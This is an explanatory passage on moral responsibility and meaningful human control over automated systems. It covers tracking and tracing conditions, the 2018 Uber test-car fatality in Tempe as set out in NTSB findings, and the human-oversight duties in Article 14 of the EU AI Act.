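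People easily underestimate how much a driver has to do when she supervises a car. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) counts what European standards and courses expect of a newly licensed driver, then estimates how much of it remains when the car both steers and controls its speed.

| | Driving by hand | Partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 128 | 114 |
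| Rules | 254 | 250 |
| Behaviours for unfamiliar situations | 65 | 81 |

The total hardly changes, and the part that grows is the part new drivers are least trained for. The counts treat checking the tyres and recovering from a skid as equally demanding, and some were inferred because nobody had studied the question. They are still evidence against the idea that a driver who no longer steers has an easy job and so no excuse for failing at it.

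### Tracking and tracing

These objections suggest that we can't tell from a supervisor's place in the hierarchy whether she is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a test that doesn't depend on her place. They developed it for the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. They base the test on a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. They apply this theory to a whole system of people and machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

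Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Whether it does depends on what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. For example, one program learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies, with good results. But it relied on the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that recognised soldiers in this way might repeatedly hit the right targets without being under anyone's control.

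Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and can also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when she hits someone, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink.

It matters that the same person understands both what a system can do and that they are responsible for its use. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap in this case because nobody has both kinds of understanding. The remedy is partly training and partly a design that lets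 users check what the system can do.

Neither condition requires anyone to act near the moment of harm. Some critics of autonomous weapons want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that people can exercise control through technology and at a distance, although they doubt that current weapons and military training meet their conditions. Control also does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because she is in control of it.

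### Whether distant reasons count

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, connect tracking with Michon's three levels. They worry that a car might count as under human control merely because it goes where its owner told it to. Control with such "very loose reins" could leave the owner responsible for manoeuvres she neither understood nor chose.

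They don't conclude that she must steer. They arrange reasons on a scale by how closely each one influences what the system does. An intention to brake is close to the car's behaviour, a plan to get home is further away, and a traffic law or social norm is further still. A system can track reasons from any part of the scale, and the distant ones may belong to designers, legislators or society.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's main example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car responded to the driver's immediate reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had braked. It failed to respond to a more distant one, his plan to arrive safely, because it didn't detect the lorry and didn't pull over when he ignored its warnings to stay alert. Better automation would have responded better to his reasons, so they conclude that more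 automation can mean more human control.

They also suggest that when reasons conflict, the system should follow the closest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their example, John's car reaches an accident and he wants to drive on. The car disconnects his pedals, pulls over and tells him to help, because his legal duty to rescue is more distant than his wish to go home. They don't insist on this policy, and a designer could give the driver's wishes more weight.

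A car can't understand reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio answer this difficulty by requiring the whole system, including its people and roads, to respond to reasons, rather than the car alone. A separate lane can keep a car away from cyclists even if nothing in the car's software represents why that matters.

It is harder to say whose reasons a machine should respond to. Almost any machine responds to somebody's reasons, even if only those of the company that wants to sell it. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that a system must track normative reasons, the reasons that actually count for or against an action. But it also argues that this creates a problem if tracking is supposed to help assign responsibility. Many versions of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, hold that everyone has the same basic reasons. If so, a system that tracks those reasons tracks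 everyone's, so tracking can't identify the person who is responsible.

Tracing can help determine whether a person who decides at a higher level is responsible. A robotaxi that drives safely to the right address tracks its passenger's reasons, but she doesn't understand its capabilities and has no reason to think she is responsible for its driving. A person's distant reasons can therefore be enough for tracking without making that person responsible. A fleet manager also decides only at the strategic level, but she is in a different position if she chooses where the cars may drive, knows how they fail and accepts responsibility for their failures.

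### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). *Blind Spot*, a summary of the car's final seconds, describes most of the steps below.

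| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her, then repeatedly changed its classification of her |
| 1.5 | Treated her as a stationary obstacle and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan |
| 0.2 | Alerted the operator that it was slowing down |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had not made it account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. They had also disabled its emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software controlled the car. Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies.

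The operator could take over at any time by braking or turning the wheel, but she was looking down towards her phone, according to the NTSB findings reported in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late to help because a car at 40 mph covers less than 4 metres in that time. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs about 50 metres to stop from that speed, so the operator would have had to notice Herzberg roughly three seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

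The argument for holding a supervisor responsible therefore applies only partly to the operator. She could have intervened, and she could foresee that a test car might make mistakes, since her job was to watch for them. But Uber set the aim of the trip and the limits on what the software could do, and its engineers were far better placed to foresee this particular failure. People at the company, who made decisions several levels above the braking, met most of the conditions for responsibility.

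Matthias's gap doesn't explain much here, because the car failed largely as a result of choices people had made and could have inspected, such as disabling the emergency braking. The split that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe fits better, since one side knew the software's limits and the other had the duty to make up for them. Tracking also failed, because a car that treats a person as a series of unrelated objects isn't responding to the reason for not hitting her. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which suggests that the fault was correctable.

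The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg was impaired and outside a crosswalk. Fortune reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, and that its self-driving unit had no standalone safety division.

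The legal consequences were less evenly spread. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Whether Uber's safety driver was a moral crumple zone depends on how strictly one defines the term. She could control where she looked, so the blame didn't fall on someone who could have done nothing. But her guilt doesn't reduce Uber's, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. Prosecutors charged only the person closest to the brake, which is the pattern that worries Elish.

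### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". One can assign each of these abilities to a level of decision, although the Act doesn't mention levels.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Where it lies |
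|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Gathering and analysing information at the level where the machine decides |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | The overseer's own judgement, at any level |
| Interpret its output correctly | Analysis, at the level of the output |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Strategic for not using it at all, otherwise the level of the output |
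| Intervene, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure | Strategic if stopping ends the work, tactical if it only suspends it, otherwise the level of the intervention |

The list doesn't require the overseer to set the system's aim. She may decide at a lower level than the people who set it, like a bank employee who signs loan refusals but has no say in the lending criteria.

Article 14 helps with tracing because it requires an overseer who understands what the system can and can't do. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't specify who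 is to blame when oversight fails.

The case of the operator in Tempe is a useful test of the list in Article 14, although the article would not have applied directly to Uber's car because the Act leaves vehicles mainly to EU vehicle-approval rules. She could override and stop the car, but it gave her no usable warning, and her employer had done little to counter her growing reliance on it. A provider that supplied only a stop button would leave an overseer in much the same position.

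The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, were due to apply mainly from August 2026, but an amending law, the Omnibus, postponed them that year. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.
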